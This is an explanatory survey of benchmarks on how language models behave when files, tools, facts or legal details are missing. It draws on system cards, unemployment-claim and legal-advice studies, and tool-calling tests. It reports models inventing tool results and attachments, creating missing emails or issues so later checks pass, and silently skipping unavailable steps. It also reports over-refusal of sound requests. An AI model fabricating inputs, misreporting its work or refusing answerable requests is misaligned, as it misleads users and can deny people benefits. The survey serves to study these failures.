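A model that can report which trivia answers it has learned may still respond as if it had received a file that nobody sent. If a user writes "Summarize the attached contract" and forgets the attachment, the summary depends on terms that are in neither the prompt nor the model's memory. Anthropic has tested its models on requests like this and published the results in *system cards*, the documents that developers release with new models to describe their tests.

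In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic calls such errors *input hallucinations*. The test has two sets of 500 prompts. In the first, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool to do it. For example, a user might ask how many customers in the company's database signed up in March. An honest reply would be that the model can't reach the database, perhaps with a query that the user could run. If the model answers that 1,284 customers signed up, as if it had run the query, the reply counts as a hallucination.

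To use a tool, a model normally writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. If no software is connected, the model can carry on and write the result itself. Anthropic found that earlier models often did this, producing a fake request followed by a fake result.

The prompts in the second set refer to something that isn't there, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or the contents of an unfilled template slot. Suppose a shop's software is supposed to paste a customer's complaint into a standard prompt, but leaves the placeholder unfilled and sends "Write a reply to this complaint: COMPLAINT_TEXT". The model should ask for the complaint, not invent one by, for example, apologizing for a late delivery.

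The score for each set is the percentage of responses without a fabrication. Because every prompt has something missing, a model that always denied having tools or attachments would score 100%. Anthropic checks for false denials in a separate audit, partly by measuring how often a model claims that it never received a tool's result when it did.

### Results by model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares four models by the percentage of their responses that contain no fabrication. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards.

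| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 | 91 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87 | 82 |

Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained at the time, but it invented the missing material in about 90 of the 500 prompts in the second set, compared with about 30 for Mythos Preview. With 500 prompts, chance can move a score by up to about 3 points in either direction. Chance could therefore explain the 2-point difference between these two models on the tool set, but the 12-point drop on missing references is too large.

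Older models appear to have done far worse. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives tool scores of 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 61.8% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, against 84.8% for Mythos Preview. On missing context, the best earlier model was Sonnet 4.6 with 80.8%, against 93.8% for Mythos Preview. (The two Mythos Preview figures match the rounded ones in Anthropic's later card.)

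The summary calls the gain on tools dramatic, but Anthropic's choice of prompts exaggerates it. To make the test hard, Anthropic kept prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated. Suppose Opus 4.6 invents a result for 500 of 5,000 requests, and a tester keeps those 500. In a second run, Opus 4.6 will handle some of them properly by chance, so it might score 26% on the test even though it handled 90% of the original requests well. Another model that fails just as often, but on unrelated requests, would score about 90%.

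Anthropic warns that this selection lowers Opus 4.6's score. It may also have lowered Opus 4.5's score, since that model is a close predecessor and probably fails on many of the same prompts. That could explain why Haiku 4.5 did better than both larger models. The later models' scores are easier to compare with one another, since Anthropic didn't choose the prompts from their failures.

### Creating the missing object

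A model with tools can go further and create the missing item. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran a test in which models operated a computer through its screen to attempt deliberately impossible tasks. In one, the user asks the model to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should report this and ask what to do, but some models wrote a new email and forwarded it. When the user asked it to tag a nonexistent issue (an entry in a software project's list of bugs and tasks), Mythos Preview sometimes created the issue and then tagged it.

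Mythos Preview did this less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and responded more to instructions not to do it. The error is harder to catch than an invented answer. As with the invented flight date, a later check will pass because the model has supplied what was missing.

### The newer system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, doesn't include the two 500-prompt sets in its honesty section, and neither does its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September. Anthropic had dropped the sets from that section by July, soon after Mythos 5's poor result, but it also dropped the questions with false premises and three of its four factual tests, so it may just have been shortening the cards.

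Both cards still include a measure of input hallucination from an automated audit. One model invents scenarios and plays the user, and another scores the tested model's behaviour on a ten-point scale. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than previous models, based on about 4,100 investigations per model. This result can't be added to the table above because the audit gives severity scores instead of percentages and combines inventing an absent file with misreporting one that is there. Anthropic also lists impossible tasks as a possible blind spot of the audit, and a request that needs an unavailable tool is an impossible task.

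OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on real conversations in which users had flagged a hallucination. This test reflects actual use, but it doesn't isolate requests with something missing. Google's SimpleQA Verified and ECLeKTic benchmarks, which Anthropic has also used, test whether a model can recall facts.

### Facts missing from the model's memory

Comparisons between companies are available for another kind of gap, facts that a model never learned. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions on about 40 subjects, and the model can't look anything up. Each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

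wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

The denominator contains only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 86% means that the model answered 86% of those questions wrongly and abstained on the rest, not that 86% of all its answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis measured that rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it came out in spring 2026. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, got about 37% wrong and abstained on about 6%, which makes the rate about 86%. The rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.7 was the most likely of the three to abstain when it didn't have the right answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

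The rate alone doesn't show which model is more useful, because it leaves out how much each one knows. In this invented example, each model answers 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Hallucination rate | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 68 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 45 | 25 |

Model A has a much higher hallucination rate, but it's the better choice when the penalty for an error is small, while Model B is better when the penalty is five points.

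Anthropic reports a *net score* for the same test, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Opus 5 had a net score of 0.49, higher than Opus 4.8's. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 scores 5 points more per hundred questions than Opus 4.8 when each error loses a point, as in the net score, but 1 point less when each error loses two.

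Net scores also don't show how often a model guesses. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could reach that score with 57% right answers and no wrong ones, a hallucination rate of zero, or with 78.5% right, 21.5% wrong and no abstentions, a rate of 100%.

### Why one skill need not carry over to another

Anthropic treats invented facts as a problem of calibration and invented attachments as a problem of self-awareness. The model has different clues in each case. When an attachment is missing, the prompt names a file but doesn't include it. In Anthropic's test of unavailable tools, the prompts don't mention which tools the model has, so it must infer from the omission that it has none. When the model never learned a fact, the prompt may be complete, so the model has to rely on something internal, like the features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those features wouldn't help it notice that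 a contract is missing.

Mythos 5 had the highest net score of any Claude model so far on two of four factual tests and roughly tied for the highest on the other two, but it did worst of the four models in the table on missing references. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer, so it gets more factual questions right but also fabricates more when context is missing.

A general willingness to guess would explain why Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on both sets of incomplete requests, since Mythos 5 also gave more wrong answers on three of the factual tests. It doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 did far worse than Mythos Preview, but only on missing references. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often on those three factual tests and had similar tool scores, and Mythos 5 was better at rejecting false premises.

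Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs less than Mythos 5 in the audit, but on factual questions it abstained less and gave more wrong answers.

The skills can differ even within a single subject. Anthropic asked models for the exact command to run a program they had not seen in training. When Mythos 5 had no way to look up the command, it always admitted that it didn't know. When it could look up the command but the user passed on a slightly wrong example from a teammate, it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the example first and correct itself afterwards. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first.

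### What explains the gains

Anthropic says little about why scores rise. It says it trains Claude to decline when it isn't confident and to avoid claiming capabilities it doesn't have, but its discussion of the tests doesn't describe the training examples or rewards. Anthropic may have trained on requests with missing files, as researchers have trained small models on unanswerable maths problems, but better scores can't confirm that. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview's improvements across the behavioural audit to both changes in training and the greater discernment of a more powerful model. Greater capability alone can't be enough, since Mythos 5 is more capable still and did worse on missing references.

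Models may sometimes fabricate a fact even though they have detected that it is missing. Anthropic used a system that translates a model's activations into short descriptions, and found cases in which Opus 5 appeared to represent a fact as invented while writing it. These cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they don't indicate how common this is.

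Outsiders can't easily check the scores on missing tools and references. Anthropic describes the types of prompt but doesn't print any, and doesn't explain who or what judged the responses. It also decides which tests to report for each model. A more informative test would pair every incomplete request with a complete version, as the maths experiments do, so that a model would also be marked wrong for saying a real attachment was missing. An independent group could run the same pairs on models from several companies.

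Developers can add checks in ordinary code without waiting for models to score better. Their software already has a list of the connected tools and uploaded files, so it can block a prompt whose template still has an empty slot, or ask for an attachment when the user mentions one but hasn't uploaded any files. It can also compare each tool result the model reports with the log of calls that were actually run. Vague references are harder to check. If a user writes "use the figures we discussed", code can confirm that there was an earlier conversation, but not that it contained the right figures.

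## Unemployment claims in Colorado: a checklist before the decision

Ordinary code can confirm that a user uploaded a file, but it can't confirm that a worker's account of losing a job contains every fact the law requires, because that takes some understanding of both the law and the account. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this judgement for unemployment claims. Colorado's labour department gave the Stanford University researchers access to the internal guides it uses to train staff.

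Unemployment insurance in the United States pays temporary income to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. A worker files a claim explaining how the job ended, and the state asks the employer for its version. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether the worker qualifies. Claimants often don't know which facts matter legally, and employers may allege misconduct without describing it. In Colorado, a dismissal for misconduct disqualifies a worker only if the conduct meets a statutory definition. The adjudicator therefore needs to know how serious the conduct was, whether it was deliberate and what the employer's policies were, and has to ask for any of these facts that are missing from the file.

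Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) watched Colorado adjudicators at work and report in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that this questioning can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own collections of questions to copy and adapt. An undisputed layoff needs little or no questioning, but such claims seem to be the minority. According to a figure cited by Afane and colleagues, adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims.

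### The false fraud accusations in Michigan

Afane and colleagues cite a scandal in Michigan as a warning. In 2013 the state deployed an automated system to identify fraudulent unemployment claims, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people (the paper dates the accusations to 2015). Some faced fines as high as $100,000. The state took money from many people's wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered, and at least one woman took her own life after the state imposed $50,000 in penalties on her.

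According to Afane and colleagues, the designers gave the system no way to detect that it had too little information, so it decided anyway. The system predates today's language models, and accusing someone of fraud is different from ruling on eligibility, so the episode is a warning about design rather than evidence of how current models behave. But deciding too early also does harm in eligibility cases. A wrong denial leaves a worker without income, and a wrong approval creates an overpayment that the state may later demand back.

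### 250 questions about Colorado law

The researchers wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law, covering quitting, dismissal for misconduct, and availability for work. In 44% of them, the researchers included every fact needed for an answer. In the other 56%, they withheld one to four critical facts, so the right response is "inconclusive".

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. The first three came out between September and December 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance with each question.

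The systems were right on 84 to 90% of the complete cases. On the incomplete ones, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM withheld a decision in only 8% of cases, Gemini 3 in 15% and GPT 5.2 in 30%. Answering "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56% overall, more than any of the four systems achieved.

The errors favoured the state over the worker. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, or 68%, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. It seems to have counted missing favourable facts against the worker. Cases that lacked only one fact were the hardest to recognize as incomplete. GPT 5.2 withheld a decision in 70% of cases with four facts missing, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in only 7% of cases with one fact missing.

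The standard prompt partly explains these low scores. It told the models to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and didn't mention that they could withhold a decision. The baseline therefore measures how models respond when an agency asks for a ruling in the most obvious way, not the most they can notice.

### A checklist applied to one claim

Afane and colleagues' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), divides the work among several "agents", which are calls to a language model that each have their own instructions. One of their example claims shows why this might help. An employer cut a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, saying the cut was permanent because of budget constraints. The worker quit within a week. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38.

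The claim looks easy to approve, since the new rate is well below the going rate. SPEC would process it as follows.

1. A retrieval step copies the relevant passages from the statutes and guides, word for word, without drawing any conclusions. For this claim, the passages state two requirements. The cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms.
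2. The first agent turns the passages into a checklist. Besides the two requirements, it lists what the guide tells adjudicators to consider, such as whether the cut applied to everyone in the same class of job and whether similar workers accepted it.
3. The second agent compares each item with the claim. It marks an item as satisfied only if it can quote a supporting passage, and otherwise as unaddressed. Here it can quote the two pay rates and the employer's budget problems. It finds nothing about other workers, and nothing about whether this worker objected.
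4. A third agent acts as supervisor. It can overturn any of the second agent's findings, and it decides whether each gap could change the outcome.
5. If a critical gap remains, SPEC returns "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts. If not, it makes a decision and cites the law.

Under these rules, SPEC should ask whether the worker objected before quitting, and probably whether colleagues took the same cut. But although the instructions tell the agents to treat unstated facts as unknown, they also let the supervisor accept a fact that follows reasonably from the stated ones. The supervisor might therefore decide that quitting within a week amounts to an objection, even though the stated facts fit both a worker who protested on the first day and one who said nothing and already had another job lined up.

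Afane and colleagues also define a gap formally. If *R* is the set of requirements and *F* the set of facts stated in the claim, the gaps are

*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *F* does not satisfy *r*},

and the system may decide only when *G* is empty. Taken literally, the formula confuses a missing fact with an unfavourable one. Suppose the claim said that the worker had accepted the lower rate in writing. The requirement to object would then be unsatisfied, and the formula would return "inconclusive", although no fact is missing and the worker is ineligible. A better definition would count a requirement as a gap only if the stated facts neither establish it nor rule it out. The agents seem to apply something like that version in practice, since SPEC decided 90% of the ineligible cases correctly.

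A missing fact may not affect the decision. Once it is clear that the worker accepted the new rate, the claim fails whether or not the cut was unreasonable, so nobody needs to find out. The second and third agents therefore have to separate critical gaps from harmless ones.

SPEC combines a sufficiency check with a kind of provenance check, because the second agent must quote its evidence. SPEC doesn't check whether the evidence is true. The agents accept any statement that nothing else in the claim contradicts, and they treat a disagreement between the worker and the employer about a decisive fact as a gap. Other rules stop the agents from reading too much into a vague sentence. For example, a finding about severity requires details of frequency, extent and intent, and a mention of a contract doesn't establish that anyone broke it.

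### Deciding less often in order to defer more often

A much simpler remedy is to tell the model when to withhold a decision. Afane and colleagues gave the three models a longer prompt that included most of SPEC's rules. They told the models to check each statutory requirement, not to assume unstated facts, and to reply "Inconclusive" when critical information was missing. The table shows the percentage of correct responses with the standard prompt and with the longer one.

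| System | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84 → 90 | 8 → 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 → 88 | 15 → 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 → 68 | 30 → 90 |
| SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5 | 89 | 89 |

GPT 5.2 learned to defer but did so too often, failing to decide many claims that were ready for a decision. Afane and colleagues call this the determination–deferral tradeoff. The evidence comes mostly from GPT 5.2, since Gemini 3 lost only 2 points, or about two cases, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on both complete and incomplete cases. SPEC runs on Sonnet 4.5, so it is fairest to compare it with that model. With the longer instructions, Sonnet 4.5 still decided more than half of the incomplete cases. SPEC decided about one in nine of them and did almost as well on the complete cases.

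The trade-off also appears when GPT 5.2 reasons in different ways. Telling it to work step by step, on top of the longer instructions, raised its score on complete cases from 68% to 87% but lowered its score on incomplete ones from 90% to 57%. Adding an explicit instruction to look for gaps changed the scores to 74% on complete cases and 87% on incomplete ones. With the same instruction and Tree-of-Thoughts, a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, it caught 96% of the incomplete cases but decided only 53% of the complete ones.

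SPEC doesn't remove the trade-off for every model. When the researchers ran it on five other models, GPT 5.2 again deferred readily and was more cautious on complete cases, while Gemini 3 tended to decide too soon. The 89% result on both kinds of case came from using SPEC with Sonnet 4.5.

The best method depends on what share of claims arrive incomplete. Afane and colleagues suggest that SPEC's advantage over other methods would probably be greater in real use, because adjudicators seek more facts in 87% of claims, while 56% of the benchmark's cases are incomplete. Their scores don't fully support this. The second column below shows the scores reweighted for a workload in which 87% of claims are incomplete.

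| Method | Correct at 56% incomplete | Correct at 87% incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Always "inconclusive" | 56 | 87 |
| Sonnet 4.5, longer instructions | 64 | 50 |
| GPT 5.2, longer instructions | 80 | 87 |
| GPT 5.2, Tree-of-Thoughts and gap instruction | 77 | 90 |
| SPEC | 89 | 89 |

SPEC's lead over Sonnet 4.5 grows, but its lead over GPT 5.2 with instructions shrinks from 9 points to 2, and Tree-of-Thoughts overtakes SPEC. Overall accuracy is a poor guide on such a workload, because a program that never decides anything scores 87%, even though it would delay every straightforward claim and give the adjudicator no idea what to ask.

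### Which step matters

To find out which parts of SPEC produce the improvement, Afane and colleagues removed or merged them one at a time.

| Version | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89 | 89 |
| Same fixed prompts for every claim | 86 | 83 |
| One agent writes the checklist and verifies the facts | 85 | 73 |
| One agent verifies the facts and reviews its own work | 85 | 70 |
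| One agent does everything | 83 | 75 |

They conclude that the supervisor contributes most, because the score on incomplete cases fell furthest, to 70%, when no separate agent reviewed the findings, but the differences are too small to support this. With 139 incomplete cases, chance could move each score by about 7 points, and the version with one agent doing everything scored 75%, even though it also has no separate supervisor. It is safer to conclude that splitting the work into three helps, by roughly 14 to 19 points on incomplete cases. SPEC normally has a model write new instructions for each claim, and using fixed prompts instead lowered the score by only 6 points.

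A comparison across the two tables suggests that the checklist itself helps even more. Sonnet 4.5 with the longer instructions caught 44% of the incomplete cases. A single agent that also had to list the requirements and match them to facts caught 75%. The versions differ in other ways, including how they retrieve the rules, so we can't attribute the whole 31-point gain to the checklist. An agency that can't afford several model calls per claim might still get much of the benefit from one.

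### When the checklist is wrong

Older legal software handled missing facts more strictly. In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers encoded statutes as decision trees, and the program deferred its decision if a required fact was missing. This kind of deterministic gate suits airline bookings, but the approach failed in law because experts had to translate every provision by hand, and the program broke when the statute changed or a case didn't fit. Standards such as "good cause" are also hard to translate into yes-or-no questions.

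SPEC avoids the hand translation by having a model write a new list for each claim, but every step can fail. If the retrieval step misses a passage or the first agent leaves out a requirement, the second agent has nothing to mark as unaddressed. A supervisor running on the same model may well overlook the same thing. SPEC decided about 15 of the 139 incomplete cases when it should have left them open, and mishandled about 12 of the 111 complete ones.

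*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) provides some independent support for making a model list facts before it looks for gaps. It studied models that check AI-written medical notes against consultation transcripts. The models detected omissions more reliably when they first listed the facts than when they compared the two texts directly. Code could also take over small parts of SPEC that need no legal judgement, such as verifying that the second agent's quotations occur in the claim or comparing a filing date with a deadline.

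The 89% figure has other limits. The researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, whereas real files are more often vague or contradictory. In their longer prompt, they also told models to assume that claimants earned enough to qualify and are available for work, although adjudicators routinely verify both. A system also gets credit for replying "inconclusive" to an incomplete case, whether or not it names the right missing fact.

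A good list of gaps also doesn't necessarily make an agency work better. Magesh and colleagues built a different tool for Colorado, which suggests follow-up topics and drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. In a randomized trial on historical claims, adjudicators liked the tool, and their questioning was much better than in the state's past records. But adjudicators who worked without it in the trial did just as well and just as fast, so a comparison with past records alone would have wrongly suggested that the tool caused the improvement. The tool may have made work more consistent across adjudicators. Nobody has yet run such a trial of SPEC.

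### Legal advice outside Colorado

A stricter test than replying "inconclusive" is to name what is missing. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) applies it to requests for legal advice in 24 US jurisdictions and six areas of law. Practising attorneys annotated 58 complete requests and 144 versions with a material fact left out. The benchmark scores models with a measure called F2, which combines precision *P* (the share of the facts a model names that really are missing) with recall *R* (the share of the missing facts that it names):

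F2 = 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*).

The formula gives more weight to recall because overlooking a decisive fact is worse than asking an unnecessary question. If a set of requests leaves out five facts and a model names four, two of them correctly, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F2 is about 0.42. The best of ten leading models scored 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44, so the typical model overlooked more than half of the missing facts.

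The models either hedged on everything or silently made up the facts they needed. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete requests and answered the complete ones directly. This is the same trade-off as in Colorado, across many more areas of law. However, *InsufficiencyBench* is stronger evidence for the problem than for the solution, because it tested models answering requests, not a procedure like SPEC.

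Three models behaved similarly in *LexPilot* (2026), where they advised members of the public on Chinese civil cases with essential details missing. They told the user about the gap only 4.2 to 7.3% of the time and predicted the verdict outright 34.4 to 41.3% of the time. Between a fifth and a third of the responses gave general advice without discussing how the missing details might matter.

*DLawBench* (2026) tests models in conversations with simulated clients. GPT-5.5, a newer model, scored only 0.562 on the benchmark's Resolution measure. *DLawBench* also reports that models often based their analysis on the client's one-sided story or mistaken view of the law. SPEC's rule that agents accept uncontradicted statements could make this failure worse. The rule is reasonable when an employer will also be heard, but riskier when a client is the only source.

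### A form with six blanks

The Colorado checklist depends on official guides that list what adjudicators need to know. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such guide. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tried a general-purpose list for personal advice. Their prompt, the Severance Schema, gives the model a form about the user with six headings: body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life. Each entry reads "[unknown]" until the system has something to put there. The prompt tells the model to name what it doesn't know briefly and ask about it if it matters. (The name comes from the television series *Severance*, in which people at work have no access to their lives outside.)

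Litvak and Liu invented ten people and 30 requests for advice, such as how to start training for a marathon. For each request, they listed the facts that could change what a safe answer is. For the marathon, these include heart conditions. GPT-5.2 then judged the responses. The table compares a plain prompt with the empty form.

| Model | Missing facts named per response | Responses with harmful advice | Usefulness (1–5) |
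|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.55 → 5.80 | 4.7% → 1.0% | 3.22 → 3.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.76 → 3.53 | 19.0% → 3.7% | 2.95 → 2.65 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.97 → 4.24 | 16.3% → 2.0% | 3.30 → 2.94 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.01 → 4.15 | 17.0% → 8.0% | 3.19 → 3.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.75 → 4.75 | 14.3% → 10.3% | 3.26 → 3.24 |

All five models named at least twice as many missing facts. Litvak and Liu write that harmful advice fell by more than half in every model, but Qwen's fell by less than a third. Two models also became noticeably less useful, presumably because they asked questions instead of answering.

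That loss may be temporary. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers answered the model's questions from the invented profile and let it respond again. Its usefulness rose from 3.24 to 3.51 with the form and fell slightly with the plain prompt. So the questions seem to have been worth asking, at least when the user answers all of them.

More surprisingly, a few relevant facts can apparently make a model behave as though it had all of them. Litvak and Liu gave models a short summary of the person, like the memory many assistants now keep about a user, without the form. Advice became more personal and more useful, but every model named fewer missing facts than it did with no information, and the share of responses with invented personal details rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. One of the study's fictional people, Amara, has occasional chest tightness. Given only the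 summary, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended marathon training to her as a way to relieve stress and didn't mention the chest tightness. When the same facts were in the form, it raised the symptom before suggesting a plan. Su and Cardie similarly found that Wikipedia passages made models less likely to ask what an ambiguous question meant.

It's less clear that the six headings cause the improvement. When the researchers replaced them with neutral labels, "SLOT_1" to "SLOT_6", Claude Sonnet 4 still named 5.64 missing facts, compared with 5.84 for the full form and 2.56 for the plain prompt. Most of the improvement may come from the instruction to name unknowns and ask about them, which none of the comparisons tests on its own. Harmful advice was lowest with the full form, at 0.3% against 1.7% for the neutral labels, but that is one response out of 300 against five. The plain prompt's rate also varied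 between experiments, from 4.7% in the main one to 2.3% in this one. The test also favours the form somewhat, because the researchers organized the profiles and the lists of important facts under the same six headings.

### Gaps in retrieved documents

SPEC also assumes that its sources are sound. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the documents they must answer from are flawed. They started with answerable questions and had language models edit the question or the documents, following 176 recipes. Some edits deleted a needed fact, while others added a contradiction or made a name ambiguous. The mildest edits left the question answerable, to catch models that refuse too easily. Four models all had to approve each edit, and a human expert who checked samples accepted about nine in ten.

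When models had one passage to read and it lacked the needed fact, they replied that information was missing in 88% of cases on average. With several documents, they did so in only 29% of cases and answered anyway in 57%. This may be partly because irrelevant passages sometimes distracted a model from the relevant one. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date.

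The 88% also makes the models look better than they are, because "missing information" was the reason they usually gave for refusing. They gave it for 21% of the single-passage questions that they could have answered, and for 82% of the questions whose documents had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income. GPT-4o, an extreme case, failed to refuse only 4.3% of the flawed questions but refused more than 60% of the sound ones. Models that missed fewer flaws tended to refuse more sound questions (correlation −0.78).

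The drop from one passage to several matters for unemployment claims because a real file contains the worker's account, the employer's reply and often further answers from both. A model has to check all of them to conclude that a fact is missing. The Colorado benchmark presents each claim as a single question, with the facts gathered in one place.

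## An airline booking agent and the checks that stop it

An airline's booking software already defines what a booking needs, so a model doesn't have to write a checklist like SPEC's for each request. The model receives these requirements in a *tool definition*, which gives the tool's name, its purpose and its *arguments*, the values that the model supplies. The definition marks some arguments as required, such as the date of the traveller's flight from Denver to Boston. The model books the flight with a *tool call*, a short structured text containing the tool's name and the values. An *agent* here is a model that carries out a task through a series of such calls.

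### Why a required field invites a made-up value

Booking software typically rejects a call without a date but accepts any date in the right format. The traveller never gave a date, so the model must either make one up or ask for it before calling. *Tool use with Claude*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives a similar example of a weather tool that requires a location. If a user asks only "What's the weather?", Claude Opus is much more likely to notice that the location is missing and ask for it, while Claude Sonnet may guess.

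Developers can also force the model to call a tool, using a setting described in Anthropic's *define tools*. The model then can't write anything to the user before the call, so it can't ask for the location first. The setting suits requests that other code has already found to be complete, but it is risky for anything that users type freely.

An invented argument can do harm even in a call that only reads data. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. When a user asked for defect trends at the bonding station, the agent searched for a station called BOND-1, but the database listed the bonding station as S4. The search returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no defects, when it actually had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

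Chethan then tested 72 tool calls by the same model, Qwen3-32B, across six industries. With free-text arguments, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. When the tools accepted only identifiers from the site's own list, it invented none, because the list contains only real identifiers. The model could still choose the wrong one, such as S3 instead of S4. A list of valid dates wouldn't stop it from guessing the traveller's date either, because 14 May would be on the list.

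### A missing argument and a missing tool

When a request lacks a required argument, the agent should ask for it, because the user can usually supply it. The user can't supply a missing tool, so in that case the agent should say that it can't do the job. *When2Call*, by Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), tests whether models can distinguish these cases. It has 3,652 questions, built from requests for which the correct tool call was known. Some requests are unchanged. For the other questions, a language model either removed the value of one required argument or wrote a related question that the tool can't answer. For example, a user might ask for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records.

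A model can call the tool, ask a question, say it can't answer, or answer directly. Answering directly is always wrong, because every question needs information that only a tool could provide. Among models from 2024, GPT-4-Turbo chose the right response for 64% of a sample of 300 questions, GPT-4o for 61% and GPT-4o-mini for 54%. Several open models from the same period asked a question in more than half of the cases with a missing argument, but the Qwen and xLAM models hardly ever said they couldn't answer.

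Ross and colleagues also trained two small models on similar questions and found the familiar problem of excessive caution. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate correct responses raised its accuracy on *When2Call* from 49% to 68%, but its accuracy on a separate test, where the requests did call for a tool, fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Training it on pairs of a better and a worse response to the same question gave 70% on *When2Call* and restored the other score to 62.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the second test also fell, and didn't fully recover.

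A newer study, *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined whole conversations. In 200 of them the user leaves out a required value, and in another 200 the testers withhold a needed tool. The missing item arrives in the next turn. The benchmark's own score depends mainly on whether the system's records are correct afterwards, and it skips the turn where the item is missing. A model can therefore fill a field with a placeholder such as "card123", repeat the call with the real value and still pass. Zhao and colleagues added a measure of how often the model asked or declined at any point in the conversation. All figures are percentages.

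| Model | Asked about a missing value | Passed | Declined when a tool was missing | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 19.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 73.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5 | 74.5 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5 | 62.5 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.5 | 66.5 | 45.5 |

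The xLAM models, which their developers trained specifically to use tools, had the highest pass rates but were the least likely to ask about missing values. The 70-billion-parameter version had the highest overall score of any open model in the study. A buyer who looked only at that score would miss that the model asks about a missing value in just one conversation out of twelve.

Most of the other models in the table were much better at asking than at declining. When a user told Qwen3-8B to fill up the car without giving an amount, it asked how many litres. When the testers withheld the refuelling tool, it skipped that step without telling the user and started the engine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking resembles ordinary conversation, whereas declining goes against training that rewards making tool calls. GPT-5.4, however, declined more often than it asked.

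A model can fail by calling a tool it doesn't have. A user asked xLAM-2-8b to buy shares, but the testers had withheld the order-placing tool. The model looked up the account and the share price, then called the missing tool anyway, with the right arguments. When the tool became available in the next turn, the model called it again, creating a duplicate order.

Zhao and colleagues had two AI raters audit 78 conversations in which a tool had been withheld, and the raters found a call to that tool in 72 of them (92.3%). This figure needs some care because the main text attributes all 78 conversations to xLAM-2-8b, while the appendix lists only 48 under that model. The appendix also leaves it unclear whether the tool was still missing at the point in each conversation that the raters examined.

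Code can easily catch a call to a missing tool by checking the name against the list of available tools, but how the system responds to that call matters more. When Zhao and colleagues replaced suspect calls with a fixed statement that the model couldn't proceed yet, success rose in 11 of 12 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Rejecting the call and telling the model to respond without a tool lowered success in 11 of 12, largely because that version often intervened at turns where a call was needed. The comparison favors the fixed statement, which used the benchmark's labels to act only at the turn where something was missing, and a deployed system wouldn't have those labels.

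### An airline whose tools accept forbidden changes

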